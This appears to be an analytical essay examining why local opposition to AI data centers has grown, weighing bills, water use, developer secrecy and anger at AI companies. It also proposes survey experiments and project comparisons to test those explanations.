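The practical explanation is that people oppose data centers because they expect higher bills, less water or more noise. The timing fits for bills, at least in the mid-Atlantic, where the cost of securing enough power jumped in 2025. Some of these fears are well founded and others are exaggerated, but even a mistaken fear about bills isn't a fear of technology. The explanation fits complaints about water less well. They are the most common, although most data centers use no more water than a large office building. But that comparison would do little to reassure people in a dry county with a small water system.

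Secrecy may make the opposition stronger. In Howell, Michigan, so many people came to oppose a data center that officials held the hearing in a high school gym, Heatmap reported. The company behind it was in the Fortune 100, but nobody would name it. Some states have restricted the nondisclosure agreements that developers ask local officials to sign, and Relae listed transparency among the main trends in the cancellations it covered. If residents believe officials are hiding something, they have little reason to trust a promise about water. That could explain why accurate information so often fails to reassure people, as in Springfield, Illinois.

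The last explanation is that people are angry at AI or the companies behind it and have no other way to act on that anger. People who have no vote on whether OpenAI trains another model can still attend a county meeting. Bryce found that opponents across the country dislike "super-rich tech oligarchs" and don't trust Big Tech. In October, protesters outside New York's City Hall demonstrated against both AI and data centers. This explanation accounts well for the speed of the change, because the public was also becoming more anxious about AI and jobs, and it explains why places with no proposed data center would ban them.

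A worker who expects to lose a job to AI has a personal interest at stake, much like a neighbor who fears noise, so this anger, like Sanders's argument, need not reflect a fear of technology.

President Trump has offered a different explanation, calling the opposition a "China PR thing." Experts told PolitiFact that this was exaggerated, according to Data Center Watch. Foreign accounts may well have spread hostile posts, but they can't explain the large majorities in polls and local votes.

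Anger at technology companies, made worse by secrecy and real local burdens, seems to explain the opposition better than NIMBY sentiment or technophobia alone. But this judgment rests on when and where opposition grew, and several possible causes intensified at the same time, as bills rose, AI improved, and companies proposed larger campuses in more places.

### How to tell the explanations apart

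A survey experiment could separate the possible reasons for opposition much better than another national poll. Researchers would describe the same building to several thousand people and randomly change one detail. Some would read that it runs AI, and others that it stores hospital and bank records. Some would read that it uses almost no water, or that a contract protects their electricity rates. The description could also name a large company as the developer, say it is a local firm, or leave it undisclosed.

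If opposition fell sharply when the building had nothing to do with AI, anger at AI would be a major cause. If it fell when the contract protected electricity rates, many people were worried about their bills. If only the distance to the respondent's home mattered, Britschgi's NIMBY explanation would look right.

Comparing real projects could also help. If the practical explanation is right, opposition should be weaker where data centers can't affect household bills and where water is plentiful, whereas if the secrecy explanation is right, it should be weaker where developers named themselves early. Trackers already record who opposed a project and what they complained about, so researchers could add whether officials had signed a nondisclosure agreement. They would need to compare projects of similar size, because the largest ones probably involve more secrecy and cause more alarm.

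Comparing data centers with another industry would test the claim about technophobia. A factory that uses as much power and water as a data center would cause its neighbors similar practical harms without raising fears about AI. If people accepted the factory much more readily, those harms couldn't fully explain the opposition to data centers.

### Have information or concessions changed minds?

The polling cited by C3 News Magazine suggests that information increases support for data centers. But national support has fallen since Navigator Research's poll in December 2025, even though awareness has almost certainly grown. This gives the industry little reason to expect that publicity alone will help, though it doesn't prove that learning about data centers makes people dislike them.

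Promises of money have also failed to overcome opposition in some cases. Heatmap reported that a Google data center project was defeated even though a school district that stood to gain revenue from it publicly supported it. Some local officials criticized colleagues who had backed the project. A man named Green told another Heatmap reporter that he doubted responsible data center development was possible, at least on terms that were "economically feasible."

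Such cases don't prove that concessions are useless. Developers tend to offer the most where opposition is already strongest, so a simple comparison would show that projects with generous terms fail more often, even if the terms helped. O'Leary, for example, made most of his concessions on Stratos after the county's vote, when many residents no longer trusted him, and hundreds of people still protested his October water application.

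About half of the contested projects in Heatmap's data have not been canceled, and TechRadar reported that developers are fighting back and have begun to win. Neither fact shows whether developers won by persuading people, offering better terms or outlasting the opposition. The most useful evidence would come from projects whose developers published their water use, power source and tax terms before asking for a vote. If those projects met as much resistance as the secretive ones, Britschgi would have a much stronger case that reasonable arguments don't work.
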